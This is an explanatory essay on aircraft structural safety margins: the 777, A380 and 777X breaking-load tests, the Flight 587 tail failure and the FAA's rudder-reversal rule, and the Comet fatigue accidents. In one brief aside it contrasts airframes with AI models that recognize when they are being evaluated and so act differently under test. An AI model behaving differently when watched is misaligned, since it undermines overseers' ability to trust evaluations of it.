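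The 777X broke in September 2019 in Everett, Washington, while six FAA observers watched from the control room. The fullest account is a Seattle Times article carried by The Columbian. Pulleys had bent the composite wings more than 28 feet upward, compared with about 9 feet at most in normal flight, where the load rarely exceeds 1.3 g. Boeing had also pressurized the cabin to about 10 pounds per square inch, which is above normal and not usually part of this test. At 1.48 times limit load, the aluminum skin under the fuselage, just behind the wheel well, buckled and tore. The air inside burst out, split the fuselage partway up its side and blew out a passenger door. The tear underneath caused the damage around the doors, although early reports had blamed a cargo door for the failure.

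The table gives each result as a margin of safety, calculated from the measured breaking load. The A380's figures use the low end of Garcia's range.

| Airplane | What broke | Load at failure, times limit load | Margin of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 777 (1995) | Wings | 1.54 | +0.027 |
| A380 (2006) | Wings, between the engines | 1.45 | −0.033 |
| 777X (2019) | Underside of the fuselage | 1.48 | −0.013 |

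### What happened after the two shortfalls

The A380 wing withstood 45% more than limit load, but this fell short of the requirement, so Airbus had to show how the production airplane would meet it.

Within weeks, in March 2006, Noël Forgeard, joint head of Airbus's parent company EADS, insisted that the wing test "will not be redone" and said only that there might be some minor local reinforcement, Flight International reported. He had an obvious interest in saying so, since the first deliveries were due that year. Airbus then strengthened the wing. Kingsley-Jones, a journalist at the same magazine, described a small package of reinforcements that workers were already adding to airplanes on the production line, while engineers planned to build the extra strength into the parts. Phil Hamblin, Airbus's head of A380 wing engineering, told him that the European regulator had gone through the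 analysis of the rupture and "has approved our approach". Formal approval was to come with the certificate, which both authorities issued in December 2006.

The FAA's guidance allows for this sequence. If a specimen fails below ultimate load, the manufacturer must find out why. Whether it must test again depends on how well it understands the failure and whether the test validates the analysis. Airbus had a good case on both counts. Its models had predicted the breaking point to within about 3%, and the repaired wing needed only about 3.4% more strength where it had broken (1.5 ÷ 1.45 ≈ 1.034).

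During a test of the 787 in May 2009, layers of carbon fiber at the joint between wing and body began to peel apart just above limit load, which Boeing's models had not predicted, according to Aerospace Testing International. Boeing blamed manufacturing problems, while insiders blamed the design. Engineers had to add fittings at 34 places, and Boeing tested the airframe again, to limit load in November and to 1.5 times limit load the following March.

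Regulators accepted analysis after the A380 wing failed its test, so nobody has loaded the reinforced wing to 1.5 times limit load. The calculation that it would hold could be wrong, because a reinforcement can move load into neighboring parts and the model had already been slightly wrong about this wing. But engineers could correct the model with thousands of measurements from the tested wing, taken at loads almost up to the target. Extrapolating 3% from such data seems safer than many of the untested load cases that regulators accept for every airliner.

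The Seattle Times expected Boeing to treat the 777X the same way, by reinforcing the area that tore and proving by analysis that this was enough. Boeing itself predicted no significant effect on the design. The FAA had still not certified the airplane in late 2026, so it has yet to give the structure final approval. In 2019 Boeing planned to deliver the first 777X in 2021. By September 2026 the plan was 2027, and GE Aerospace, which makes the engines, was confident that an engine seal problem would not delay it further, according to KSL's *GE Aerospace confident GE9X mid-seal issue will not delay Boeing 777X*. Two months later Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* reported that certification was heading for another delay. The torn fuselage doesn't seem to be delaying the airplane. Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, has attributed further delays to the engines, which also await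 certification, according to *Boeing meldet neue Verzögerungen bei der 777X*.

### "No margin at ultimate load"

The three breaking loads were within about 6% of each other, although the airplanes came from two companies, the tests spanned 24 years, and the structures broke in different places. The obvious explanation is that all three design teams were aiming for a safety factor of 1.5.

In an interview quoted in HeraldNet's *A380 wing tests* (2006), Garcia said the calculations had already shown that the wing had "no margin at ultimate load". Airbus, he added, "had a weight saving programme and played the game to achieve ultimate load". Airbus therefore expected the wing to break almost exactly at the required load, and it broke slightly below it.

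Airbus cut weight throughout the wing. *Supersize Wings*, an account by Bray, one of the wing's senior engineers, describes a new way of machining the metal skins, because the usual methods left some material that the structure didn't need. Airbus also made about half of the main ribs from carbon fiber and reduced the loads on the wing. The flight controls move the wing's surfaces to relieve the forces on it in maneuvers and turbulence, and the airplane pumps fuel toward the wingtips after takeoff. Together, these load-reducing measures saved more than two and a half tonnes of wing weight.

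Airbus responded to the lower loads by removing metal from the wing until its margin of safety was back at zero, rather than leaving the wing unchanged and keeping a higher margin. This was understandable, since the rules allow a margin of zero and every extra kilogram increases fuel use for the life of the airplane. Engineers can see even a small surplus as excess weight. In *QF 32 and the Airbus A380* (2012), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Bernd Sieker called the 777's 1.54 a near-perfect result, because the wing met the specification without being much heavier than necessary.

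Aiming for a margin of zero makes a failed test fairly likely. Suppose that predictions of a wing's breaking load are typically off by 3% in either direction (a standard deviation of 3%). A wing with a predicted margin of zero then has an even chance of breaking too early. Making it 4% stronger would raise its chance of passing to about 90%, but by the rule of thumb from older aluminum airplanes, strengthening the whole structure that much would add about 2.4% to its weight. Every airplane in the fleet would carry that weight on every flight. A near miss is much less of a setback if the regulator accepts a local reinforcement and a corrected analysis, which makes zero a more attractive target.

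Breaking loads are a poor guide to which airliner is safer. The required factor sets a minimum, and competition to save weight discourages manufacturers from exceeding it by much. The 777's margin was 0.06 higher than the A380's, but most of that gap probably reflects how accurately each company hit the same target. If the law had required a factor of 1.4, the A380 would probably have broken near 1.4.

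### One new airframe and a few load cases

Few measures of safety are as direct as a breaking load. It is measured in physical units, regulators can watch the test, and a wrong prediction is hard to explain away once the airframe has broken. An airframe also responds to a load the same way whether or not it is being tested, unlike AI models that recognize when they are being evaluated.

A manufacturer usually breaks only one airframe, and other copies will be a little stronger or weaker. Suppose 777 wings vary in strength with a standard deviation of 3%, and the one Boeing broke was exactly average. About one wing in five would then break below 1.5 times limit load, but practically none would break near limit load itself, which would be more than 11 standard deviations below the average. With scatter this small, the reserve easily covers the differences between airplanes, though a single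 test can't show how large the scatter is.

The specimen may also differ from the airplanes that passengers fly in. AIN noted that Airbus had refined the A380 wing since building the set it tested. A static specimen is also new, so its test can't reveal cracks that grow under repeated loads. AFP's *Airbus to inspect 16 A380s after cracks found on plane wings* (2026) reported that such cracks led to urgent inspections of A380 wings in June 2026. Manufacturers use a separate airframe to look for such cracks. By July 2026 Boeing had put a second airframe of the 777-9, the first version of the 777X, through more than 63,000 of a planned 120,000 simulated flights, according to its *Bending the 777-9* (2026).

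The rig is no help at all in judging whether the limit load is right. Engineers calculate that load beforehand and program the rig to apply 1.5 times the result. If they have underestimated it, the airframe can still pass. Suppose the 777's true limit load had been 20% higher than Boeing calculated. The wings would have broken under exactly the same force, and the report would still have given 1.54, but the real ratio would have been

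1.54 ÷ 1.2 = 1.28.

Engineers check the predicted loads by measuring loads on instrumented airplanes in flight. These flights stay well below the loads applied in the test rig. Under EASA's guidance, they generally need not go beyond about 80% of limit load, and engineers extrapolate the rest. They need not cover the gust cases, because engineers can't produce a gust of the right strength on demand. If the measured loads are higher than predicted, EASA expects the manufacturer to find the fault in its analysis instead of just applying a correction factor. Both the flights and the rig tests depend on engineers having identified the right maneuvers, so an airplane that meets every strength requirement can still break in a maneuver that nobody considered.

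## Flight 587: a tail that was stronger than required and still broke

On November 12, 2001, the tail fin of an American Airlines Airbus A300-600 broke off over New York under about twice its limit load. Regulations required it to hold 1.5 times that load. All 260 people aboard Flight 587 and five people on the ground died. After an investigation of almost three years, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the first officer had overloaded the fin by his use of the rudder pedals and that no defect had contributed to its failure.

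### Seven seconds

Flight 587 left Kennedy airport for Santo Domingo about 100 seconds after a Japan Air Lines Boeing 747. Large airplanes leave strong swirls of air behind them, and Flight 587 flew through the 747's wake twice. Controllers had kept the two airplanes the required distance apart, and the researcher who modeled the wake later testified that it was "nothing extraordinary".

According to the NTSB's accident report, *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004), the first encounter only jolted the airplane. The second came 15 seconds later, at about 240 knots (276 mph). The first officer, who was flying, turned the control wheel hard to the right and pushed the right rudder pedal to its stop. He then pushed the left pedal, the right, the left and the right again. The fin broke off about seven seconds after he began.

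The rudder is a hinged panel on the back edge of the fin. When a pilot pushes the right pedal, the nose swings to the right while the airplane keeps travelling in nearly the same direction, so it flies slightly sideways. The angle between the nose and the direction of travel is the sideslip angle. If the pilot holds the pedal down, the sideslip angle typically peaks at 1.5 to 1.6 times the value at which it then settles.

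At the furthest point of the swing, the air striking the fin from the side and the deflected rudder push the fin in opposite directions, so the two forces partly cancel. Centering the rudder at that moment increases the load on the fin because it removes the opposing force. Pushing the opposite pedal increases it further, since both forces then act in the same direction. It also sends the nose back across the center and further out on the other side.

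| Seconds before the fin broke | Rudder angle | Sideslip angle |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | 11° left | about 4° left |
| 1.6 | 10.2° left | about 7° left |
| 0 | 10° to 11° right | 11° to 12° right |

The size of the rudder angle hardly changed, but the sideslip angle almost tripled. The rudder and sideslip were on the same side each time, so their forces added up.

The wake alone barely disturbed the airplane. When investigators simulated the second encounter without control movements, the sideslip stayed below 2.5 degrees. The airplane's natural stability would have straightened it if the first officer had stopped moving the controls at any point before the fin failed. He probably didn't realize that he was causing the motion, and the captain seems to have blamed the wake too.

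### Estimating the load

No instrument measured the force on the fin, so investigators worked it out from the airplane's motion. The flight data recorder didn't store the sideslip angle, and it received rudder readings only twice a second, after a filter had smoothed them. The NTSB built a simulation of the A300-600 from Airbus's data, fed in the recorded control movements and compared the simulated motion with the recorded motion. They diverged at about the time of a loud bang on the cockpit voice recorder, which helped establish when the fin failed.

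The investigators next had to turn the angles into loads. Airbus had designed the fin with a model in which the load grows in proportion to the rudder and sideslip angles. At the angles Flight 587 reached, air was starting to separate from parts of the fin, as it does from a stalling wing, so the model could overestimate the load. Airbus therefore computed the airflow around the whole airplane under the investigators' direction.

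The result was a bending moment, which measures how hard the air was trying to snap the fin at its base. It came to between 1.58 and 1.84 million newton-meters (Nm). The limit load for the A300-600 fin was 861,650 Nm, so the fin failed at between

1,580,000 ÷ 861,650 = 1.83 and 1,840,000 ÷ 861,650 = 2.14 times limit load.

Both ends of the range could be off by another 5%, but even then the lowest figure would be 1.74, well above the required 1.5. Airbus had an interest in a high estimate, because a high load would show that its fin was not at fault. But the airflow calculation was meant to correct a model whose estimates were too high, and other evidence supports the result.

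### How strong the fin was

Some of that evidence is from 1986, when Airbus loaded a complete fin until it broke. It used the fin of the A310-300, which has the same structure, and first kept it in a hot, damp chamber for three weeks, since heat and moisture can weaken composites. The fin broke at 1,677,700 Nm. Measured against the A300-600's limit load, its margin of safety was

1,677,700 ÷ (861,650 × 1.5) − 1 = +0.30.

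The 777's wings had a margin of less than +0.03 in their test, so the fin was unusually strong by the usual measure. The breaking load in the 1986 test lies inside the range that investigators calculated for Flight 587, so the fin broke at about the load that should break a sound fin.

Investigators still had to rule out a weak tail. The same airplane had flown through severe turbulence in 1994, injuring 47 people, so they had reason to suspect hidden damage. Laboratories examined the wreckage with ultrasound, X-rays and electron microscopes and found no sign of fatigue on any of the broken surfaces. In one sample, two of 124 layers of carbon fiber lay at the wrong angle, but that sample did not come from the fitting that broke first.

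Six main fittings held the fin to the fuselage. Each ended in a lug, a thick piece of composite with a hole for a metal pin. NASA and Airbus separately analyzed how the failure might have started, and both concluded that the right rear lug had most probably broken first. They also considered other causes, including a buckled skin and a vibrating rudder. After the lug broke, the other fittings would have failed in sequence without further increase in load, which explains why the whole fin came off almost at once.

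To check these models, the NTSB had three rear fittings pulled apart in Hamburg in 2003 and 2004, under loads that matched the accident.

| | Force on the lug (kN) |
|---|---|
| Limit load | 475 |
| Ultimate load | 712 |
| Flight 587, estimated | 804 to 944 |
| Complete fin, 1986 | 905 |
| First fitting | 907 |
| Second fitting | 893 |
| Third fitting | 953 |

The first test stopped at 907 kN, when the lug had already started to crack. The third fitting was seriously damaged at 953 kN. After a pause, it held until 1,093 kN, but by then the damage had changed how the load reached it. All three failed in the same way as the lug from Flight 587. The NTSB concluded that the fin had performed consistently with its design and certification.

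### A load outside the rules

With a strength of 1.95 times limit load, the fin seemed to have plenty in reserve. Measured against the load the first officer created, the same strength gives a ratio of between

1,677,700 ÷ 1,840,000 = 0.91 and 1,677,700 ÷ 1,580,000 = 1.06.

The tail had lost its safety margin without losing any strength. A margin is only as reliable as the load estimate it is based on, and here that estimate was too low.

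Airbus had calculated the limit load for the conditions it was required to consider. The worst of these for the rear fittings was a sideways gust. Section 25.351 of the US regulations also covered the rudder, but only for a single maneuver in which the pilot suddenly pushes one pedal as far as it goes, holds it while the nose swings out and settles, and then centers the rudder. It didn't cover centering the rudder at the furthest point of the swing, let alone pushing the opposite pedal.

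At the NTSB's public hearing, an Airbus loads specialist said that a reversal would produce loads "a little bit higher" than the required maneuver. That might be true of one reversal, but Flight 587 had four. An FAA engineer testified that no historical evidence since 1953 would lead the agency to think the design loads for fins were inadequate. By then, two Airbus fins had exceeded ultimate load in service, in 1991 and 1997. In an internal memorandum of June 1997, Airbus acknowledged that the second fin could have reached its ultimate load. The NTSB later recommended requiring manufacturers to report such events to regulators immediately.

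Many pilots believed that no movement of the controls could break an airliner below its maneuvering speed. American's manual gave this speed as 270 knots, and Flight 587 was flying at about 251 when the fin broke. An FAA handbook encouraged the belief by telling pilots that below this speed "any combination of flight control usage" shouldn't create an excessive load. But engineers use the maneuvering speed to account for only one full movement of one control from steady flight, not repeated movements or full use of two controls together.

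The belief is understandable, since stalling does protect the wing from a hard pull on the stick at low speeds. Pilots also knew that the A300-600 had a rudder travel limiter, which reduces how far the rudder can move as speed rises. The limiter doesn't restrict the number or timing of the movements, which created the danger, but American's manager of A300 standards thought that it ruled out any risk of damage.

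The pedal design made it easy to apply too much rudder. At 240 knots, the pedal reached its stop after about 30% of the travel it had on the ground, with only about 30 pounds of force. Airbus estimated that the first officer pushed with up to 140 pounds. In ground tests at Toulouse, three pilots who tried to use half of the available pedal travel pressed hard enough to get full rudder. The NTSB found that the A300-600 had the lightest pedal forces of the airliners it compared.

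The first officer's training probably contributed as well. In an American Airlines simulator exercise, instructors told pilots that they were taking off behind a 747, and the simulator rolled the airplane past 90 degrees while making the controls less effective. A heavy airliner is very unlikely to roll that far in a wake. In 1997 a captain saw the first officer react to a minor wake in a Boeing 727 with a series of rapid, full rudder movements. When the captain questioned him, he insisted that the company's course had taught him to do it.

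The NTSB listed the pedals first and the training second as contributing factors, but two of its five members wanted the training first. One of them, Carol Carmody, argued that the rudder system had not been an issue in some 16 million hours until a pilot trained in American's course flew the airplane. The service record doesn't quite support her. By early 2004, the A310 and A300-600 had each experienced three events in which pilots' use of the rudder took the fin beyond limit load, including one at the German airline Interflug years before the course existed. The older A300B2/B4 had none in 9.8 million hours, though three or four would be expected at the same rate. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the controls mattered apart from the training.

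The load on the fin therefore depended on the pedals, the simulator training and one pilot's habits, and the strength calculation included none of these. The first officer was trying to save the airplane, whereas some users of an AI system deliberately look for its weak points.

### Three fins that held

In February 1991, an Interflug A310 broke off its approach to Moscow because the runway was blocked. The pilot pushed on the control column while the autopilot was flying the climb, and the airplane pitched up steeply and stalled repeatedly. During the recovery he used the rudder in alternating directions, with only about a third of full pedal movement. This did no harm at low speed, but at high speed it loaded the fin to 1.55 times limit load at one peak and 1.35 at another. None of the 109 people aboard was hurt.

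American Airlines Flight 903, an A300-600, stalled near West Palm Beach, Florida, in May 1997 after its crew let the speed fall too low. The flight controls swung back and forth for about 34 seconds. The first fully recorded reversal loaded the fin to 1.53 times limit load, and later reversals that the recorder missed probably also took it past ultimate load. One passenger was seriously injured, but the crew landed the airplane.

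| Event | Peak load on the fin, times limit load |
|---|---|
| Interflug, 1991 | 1.55 |
| American 903, 1997 | 1.53 |
| American 587, 2001 | 1.83 to 2.14 |
| Air Canada 190, 2008 | 1.29 |

The FAA's *Yaw Maneuver Conditions* (2022), which introduced a new design rule, says that the Interflug airplane and Flight 903 escaped a similar catastrophe only because their fins were stronger than required. "Only" may be slightly too strong, because both loads come from Airbus's proportional model, which can overestimate, and they exceed the required 1.5 times limit load by just 2% and 3%. A fin that barely met the requirement might have survived, but the rules did not guarantee it, and the extra strength was there for reasons unrelated to rudder reversals.

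It can be hard to tell whether a structure has used up some of its reserve. American inspected the Flight 903 airplane in 1997 and found no damage to the fin. In March 2002, after Flight 587 crashed, a more thorough inspection found that layers of composite had separated around the hole of the right rear lug, damage that normally can't be seen unless the pin is removed. The second and third fittings in the Hamburg tests came from this airplane. Both still reached their design strength, so the hidden damage had done little harm.

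Air Canada Flight 190 flew into another aircraft's wake over the state of Washington in January 2008. Its pilot made four rudder reversals, and the load on the tail reached 1.29 times the limit, which the ordinary safety factor of 1.5 was enough to cover. By then, pilots had received years of bulletins and training warning against such reversals.

A larger safety factor might not have stopped the first officer from breaking Flight 587's fin. The old American factor of 2.0 would have required the fin to hold 1.72 million Nm, which is still within the estimated range of loads.

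### Three full reversals

The FAA began with warnings and training. In 2006 it sponsored a survey of airline pilots around the world, which found that they used the rudder more than FAA experts had thought, and often in ways that manufacturers didn't recommend. Some reported making reversals. Many, including some who had received specific training, didn't know that they should avoid reversals even below maneuvering speed. The agency concluded that reversals would continue and that the airplane had to withstand them.

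Its new rule, Section 25.353, took effect on January 23, 2023, more than 21 years after the accident. The FAA's *Rudder Control Reversal Conditions* (2022), a guide for manufacturers, sets out the maneuver that engineers must now analyze:

1. The airplane is flying straight, and the pilot suddenly pushes one pedal as far as it will go, with a force of 200 pounds.
2. When the nose reaches its furthest swing, the pilot pushes the opposite pedal fully, within 0.4 seconds.
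3. The pilot does the same at the next two furthest swings, which makes three reversals.
4. At the furthest swing after that, the pilot centers the rudder.

This timing is close to the worst possible because each reversal comes when the sideslip is greatest. Engineers must check the maneuver at every speed from the minimum at which the pilot can control the airplane with an engine out to the design cruising speed.

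The older maneuver with a single push still applies. It produces a limit load, which engineers multiply by 1.5. The loads from the three reversals are treated as ultimate loads, so they are not multiplied. Suppose the single push puts 100 kN on a fitting and the three reversals put 180 kN on it. The fitting must hold 150 kN for the single push and 180 kN for the reversals, so it must be designed for 180 kN. If the reversals produced only 140 kN, it would have to be designed for 150 kN.

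The rule can leave out the factor because the maneuver is much harsher than anything pilots should do and the FAA expects it to be rare. The reserve is now in the assumed load instead of the multiplier. The structure may bend permanently during the maneuver, provided the airplane can still fly and land safely. But if a pilot does make three full reversals at the worst moment, the rule guarantees no reserve beyond the cautious strength values that engineers normally use.

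The FAA lets manufacturers meet the rule without a stronger fin by using flight-control software that limits the rudder, as long as the software normally runs throughout the flight. If the crew wouldn't notice the software's failure, the chance of its being out of action must be below 1 in 1,000. The FAA expects most manufacturers to use such software because it adds little or no weight. The agency estimated the cost at $300,000 for each new large model and $235,000 for each new business jet, or about $1.07 million in total for the four designs it expected over ten years. Without such software, a fin like Flight 587's would have needed to be around 10% stronger to survive the top of the estimated range.

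### The manufacturers' objections

Airbus and Textron Aviation, which makes business jets, wanted the rule to require one reversal instead of three. They argued that reversals were rare, that the airplane in the Flight 587 accident was unusual, and that one reversal would cover every other known incident. They also argued that requiring three might add weight or lead to harmful changes in the controls, and that better training would do more good.

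The FAA replied that all five events it had studied involved repeated reversals. Manufacturers' own data showed that the sideslip grows until the third reversal and then hardly increases, so three reversals capture most of the possible load. Pilots had also made reversals in 2005 and 2008 despite the training. The FAA's argument is stronger. A rule that covered every known incident except Flight 587 would leave out the only one that destroyed an airplane, and setting the limit where the load levels off avoids having to guess how many times a frightened pilot will push the pedals.

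Airbus also asked the FAA to let it comply by using a system that would warn pilots when they were misusing the rudder. The FAA refused because rudder reversals tend to happen when pilots are startled and busy, and a warning works only if they react correctly at that moment.

Airbus asked the FAA to extend the requirement to airplanes whose pilots move the rudder by muscle power alone, as the European rule does. The FAA limited its rule to powered rudders because it had found no case of full reversals on an airplane with an unpowered one, where the pilot feels the resistance of the air directly. At least one manufacturer would also have had to strengthen its fins, at a much higher cost.

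Airbus and Bombardier were also worried about older designs. The FAA confirmed that new designs must comply and said it would decide case by case about changes to existing ones. Since Flight 587, the agency had been asking applicants for new designs to show that their airplanes could survive repeated reversals, so many manufacturers were ready for the rule.

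## The Comet: a strong cabin that failed from repeated loading

In January and April 1954, two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners to carry passengers, broke up over the Mediterranean, killing 56 people. Both were flying normally, unlike Flight 587, whose fin broke under an extraordinary load. De Havilland had designed the Comet's cabin to hold two and a half times the pressure of an ordinary flight, but after about a thousand flights, cracks had weakened at least one of the two cabins so much that ordinary pressure burst it.

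### A cabin with strength to spare

The Comet cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of its day, so its cabin had to hold air at a much higher pressure than the air outside. The difference reached 8.25 pounds per square inch (psi), about 50% more than was then usual. Engineers called this working pressure P and stated the strength requirements as multiples of it. The official British investigation, the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry* (1955), gives the multiples:

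| | Multiple of P | Pressure (psi) |
|---|---|---|
| Working pressure | 1 | 8.25 |
| Required without permanent deformation | 1⅓ | 11 |
| Required without failure | 2 | 16.5 |
| De Havilland's test | 2 | 16.5 |
| De Havilland's design | 2½ | 20.6 |

If P is treated as the limit load, British rules required a factor of safety of 2.0, and de Havilland's design factor of 2.5 gave a margin of safety of 2.5 ÷ 2 − 1 = +0.25. The 777's wings had a margin of +0.027 in their test. The Comet's margin was only a design value, because nobody had burst a complete cabin to check it.

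De Havilland wanted the extra strength partly to guard against a window or door giving way. It also believed that a cabin which survived 2P undamaged would never fail from fatigue at P. Fatigue is the growth of cracks under repeated loads, each far too small to break the part alone. The Air Registration Board, which drew up Britain's airworthiness requirements, shared this belief. It was plausible because a stronger structure is usually under less stress, and metal under less stress lasts longer.

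By the middle of 1952 engineers had begun to doubt that static strength was enough, and in June 1953 the Board proposed that new cabins should also withstand 15,000 applications of 1¼ P. In response, De Havilland took a 26-foot front section of cabin that it had already used for strength tests and repeatedly pressurized it to P. The section had withstood 18,000 applications by September, and the test ended when the skin failed at the corner of a window. De Havilland wanted each Comet to last about 10,000 flights, and none had yet made more than about 800. The company concluded that the cabin was safe with an ample margin.

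### 1,290 flights and 900 flights

On January 10, 1954, a Comet registered as G-ALYP broke up near Elba while climbing through about 27,000 feet. It had made 1,290 pressurized flights. The airline, BOAC, stopped its Comet services, and a committee of engineers looked for the cause, which they thought was most likely fire. They worried about fatigue in the wings but not in the cabin, because de Havilland's designers still believed the 18,000 test cycles had shown that the cabin was safe from it. BOAC modified the airplanes to address every cause the committee could think of and resumed flights on March 23.

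Sixteen days later G-ALYY broke up near Naples at a similar point in its climb. It had made 900 pressurized flights. Both airplanes had passed a test at 11 psi, a third above working pressure, about two months before they were lost.

The Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE), a government research center, then tested a complete Comet, G-ALYU, which had already made 1,230 pressurized flights. Engineers put the fuselage in a tank, filled both with water, and pumped more water into the cabin to raise the pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a cabin full of it would do little damage if it burst, whereas one full of air would have exploded like a 500-pound bomb. The engineers also bent the wings to imitate gusts, and about every thousand simulated flights they raised the pressure towards 11 psi. After 1,830 simulated flights, the cabin tore open from the corner of an escape hatch during one of these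 higher-pressure tests. Pressurizing it a few more times to its normal working level would have had much the same effect.

| Cabin | Flights and test cycles before failure |
|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section | 18,000 |
| G-ALYU, in the tank | 3,060 |
| G-ALYP, Elba | 1,290 |
| G-ALYY, Naples | 900 |

The lost airplanes had flown less than half as many times as G-ALYU, which troubled Walter Tye, the Board's chief technical officer. He thought that if the average life was 3,000 flights, two airplanes were unlikely to both fail at around 1,000. The RAE replied that highly stressed structures built to the same drawings commonly differ in fatigue life by a factor of at least nine. The longest of the three lives was only 3.4 times the shortest. P. B. Walker, head of the RAE's structures department, also estimated that 3,060 flights in the tank might equal about 2,500 in service, because the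 test left out vibration and the loads of takeoff and landing.

Tye couldn't suggest another cause. By then a fishing boat had recovered a piece of G-ALYP's roof that held two windows for radio aerials, and experts found signs of fatigue at a bolt hole beside one of them. The court attributed the Elba accident to fatigue. The wreckage of G-ALYY lay too deep to recover, so the court said that the same cause was at least possible.

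Fatigue life varies far more than the 20% that the Royal Air Force allowed for in strength, so a single test is also weak evidence of endurance. If lives range ninefold, a specimen that lasts 18,000 cycles could be the best of its kind, and the worst might last only 2,000. De Havilland's test would then have fallen well short of proving a life of 10,000 flights, even if the specimen had been identical to the production airplane.

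### How a crack grows until the skin tears

Air pressure stretches the skin of a cabin. At a window, the tension has to pass around the opening, which raises the stress at the corners. Engineers call this a stress concentration. De Havilland had calculated a stress of 28,000 psi near the Comet's window corners, less than half of the roughly 65,000 psi at which the alloy broke, but this was an average over two or three inches of skin. The RAE measured how much G-ALYU's skin stretched and estimated a stress of 43,000 psi at the very edge of the window.

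The RAE later tested another Comet, G-ALYR, to watch the cracks develop. *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962) reported that every crack started at a rivet hole a little way in from the edge. The stress around the outer row of holes was about 20,000 psi, but a sharp-edged hole can triple the stress beside it, to about 60,000 psi. The rivets helped to attach a reinforcing frame around the window, so the reinforcement also introduced weak points at the rivet holes.

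The Comet's windows had rounded corners with a radius of 3 inches, though many people have heard that they were square. The corners of the escape hatches had a radius of 4 inches. The stress was about 20% higher at the windows than at the hatches, which Atkinson and colleagues thought might partly explain why the windows in the middle of the cabin cracked first.

They followed one crack from the third window on the left side:

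| Pressure cycles | Length of crack (inches) | Growth per cycle (inches) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,248 | 0.20 | about 0.002 |
| 5,948 | 4.40 | 0.009 |
| 6,042 | 6.25 | 0.10 |

The first growth rate is typical of the early cracks in this test. Inspectors saw no crack for the first 5,248 cycles, nearly 90% of the cabin's life at that corner, although they had stripped the paint and knew where to look. The crack took another 700 cycles to reach the nearest frame, one of the hoops that stiffen the fuselage, and only 94 more to become so dangerous that the engineers stopped to repair the window.

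At another window the engineers let a crack grow. It reached 7.1 inches and then, in a single cycle, ran to about 12 feet. A crack concentrates stress at its tip, and the concentration increases with the crack's length. Once stress multiplied by the square root of crack length exceeds a limit that depends on the material, the crack tears through the metal at once, without further load cycles.

The same quantity governs the slower growth before that. A law that Paul Paris and Fazil Erdogan published in 1963 says that

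growth per cycle = A × (stress range × √(π × crack length))^m,

where A and m depend on the material. Withey (2019), in *The Real Story of the Comet Disasters*, used the old tank measurements to estimate m as 5 for the Comet's skin. Raising the stress by 20% would then make a crack grow 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, times as fast. Doubling the length of the crack would make it grow 5.7 times as fast at the same stress. In a real Comet the effect of length was weaker at first, because the crack was growing away from the highly stressed window corner.

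Withey calculated a life of 1,272 cycles for G-ALYP, close to the 1,290 flights it made. Some of this agreement must be luck, because under a fifth-power law a 5% error in the stress changes the calculated life by more than a fifth. Withey also already knew how many flights the airplane had made. Still, the calculation shows that a small defect at a bolt hole could plausibly have destroyed the airplane that early.

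The square-root rule also explains how both lost Comets could have passed a strength test two months earlier. If a 7.1-inch crack tears through the skin at 8.25 psi, the critical length at 11 psi is about

7.1 × (8.25 ÷ 11)² = 4.0 inches.

A cabin that survives 11 psi could therefore still contain a crack of nearly 4 inches. At the growth rates in the table, a cabin with such a crack would fail after a little over a hundred more flights. From its flying hours, G-ALYP seems to have made about 165 flights after its test. The test correctly showed that the cabin could bear 1⅓ P that day, but the cabin's capacity was falling with every flight. A test result like this should be relied on only for a limited time, which here would have been a matter of weeks.

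### The overload that spoiled the endurance test

De Havilland's engineers at first doubted that the stress at the window could be 43,000 psi, because their test section had survived twice the pressure. That would have meant a stress of 86,000 psi, about 30% more than the alloy could bear. The court's technical assessors explained that the metal at the corners had stretched permanently instead of breaking. It had also become more resistant to fatigue.

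A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that the metal at the edge starts to stretch permanently at 45,000 psi, about the minimum the alloy's specification allowed, and that its stress can't rise higher.

1. In a new cabin at working pressure, the stress at the edge is 43,000 psi. It returns to zero when the pressure is released.
2. At 2P the stress would reach 86,000 psi if the metal stayed elastic. The metal stretches instead, and the stress stops at 45,000 psi.
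3. When the pressure drops to zero, the surrounding skin springs back to its original size. The stretched metal is now too big for its place, so the skin around it squeezes it. Its stress is 45,000 − 86,000 = −41,000 psi, where the minus sign means compression.
4. The next time the cabin reaches working pressure, the stress rises by the usual 43,000 psi, but only to −41,000 + 43,000 = 2,000 psi.

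Cracks grow mainly when tension pulls them open. In a new cabin, each flight would put the edge under 43,000 psi of tension, but in the overloaded cabin the same pressure would cause almost none. Real metal hardens as it stretches, so the actual benefit was smaller. The same principle applies around rivet holes.

Before the long fatigue test, de Havilland had loaded the front section it used to 2P twice, and to pressures between P and 2P nearly twenty more times. G-ALYU had never gone above 1⅓ P. The strength tests had made the section more resistant to fatigue than the cabins passengers flew in. De Havilland's chief structural engineer, R. H. T. Harper, knew that an overload might have this effect, but he thought 18,000 cycles left such a large margin that it didn't matter. The court considered this reasonable given what people knew at the time.

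The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a modern review of the accidents, attributes the long test life largely to the overload. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's assessors more cautiously called it at least a partial explanation. The test section also had a stiff bulkhead near the windows, which may have changed the stresses there, and it carried no wing loads. In G-ALYR, which the RAE also tested without wing loads, the first dangerous crack took about twice as many cycles as in G-ALYU. Chance must have contributed too, but the test section lasted 20 times as long as G-ALYY, more than double the ninefold scatter that engineers expected. The overload is the best explanation for much of the difference, but its share is unknown.

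As an immediate remedy, the Board decided to ask for at least two airframes of certain new types, one for static tests and one for fatigue tests. The FAA quotes a British rule of July 1956 that required a fatigue test on a complete cabin "which has not been used previously for strength test work".

### Safe life and the B-47

De Havilland's target of 10,000 flights was an example of the safe-life approach. Engineers work out how long a part can serve before its strength is likely to fall below the design strength, and operators retire it by then. TU Delft's *Design philosophies*, a teaching text, also calls this "safety by retirement". It can work well, but the calculated life is valid only if the part is used as the engineers assumed.

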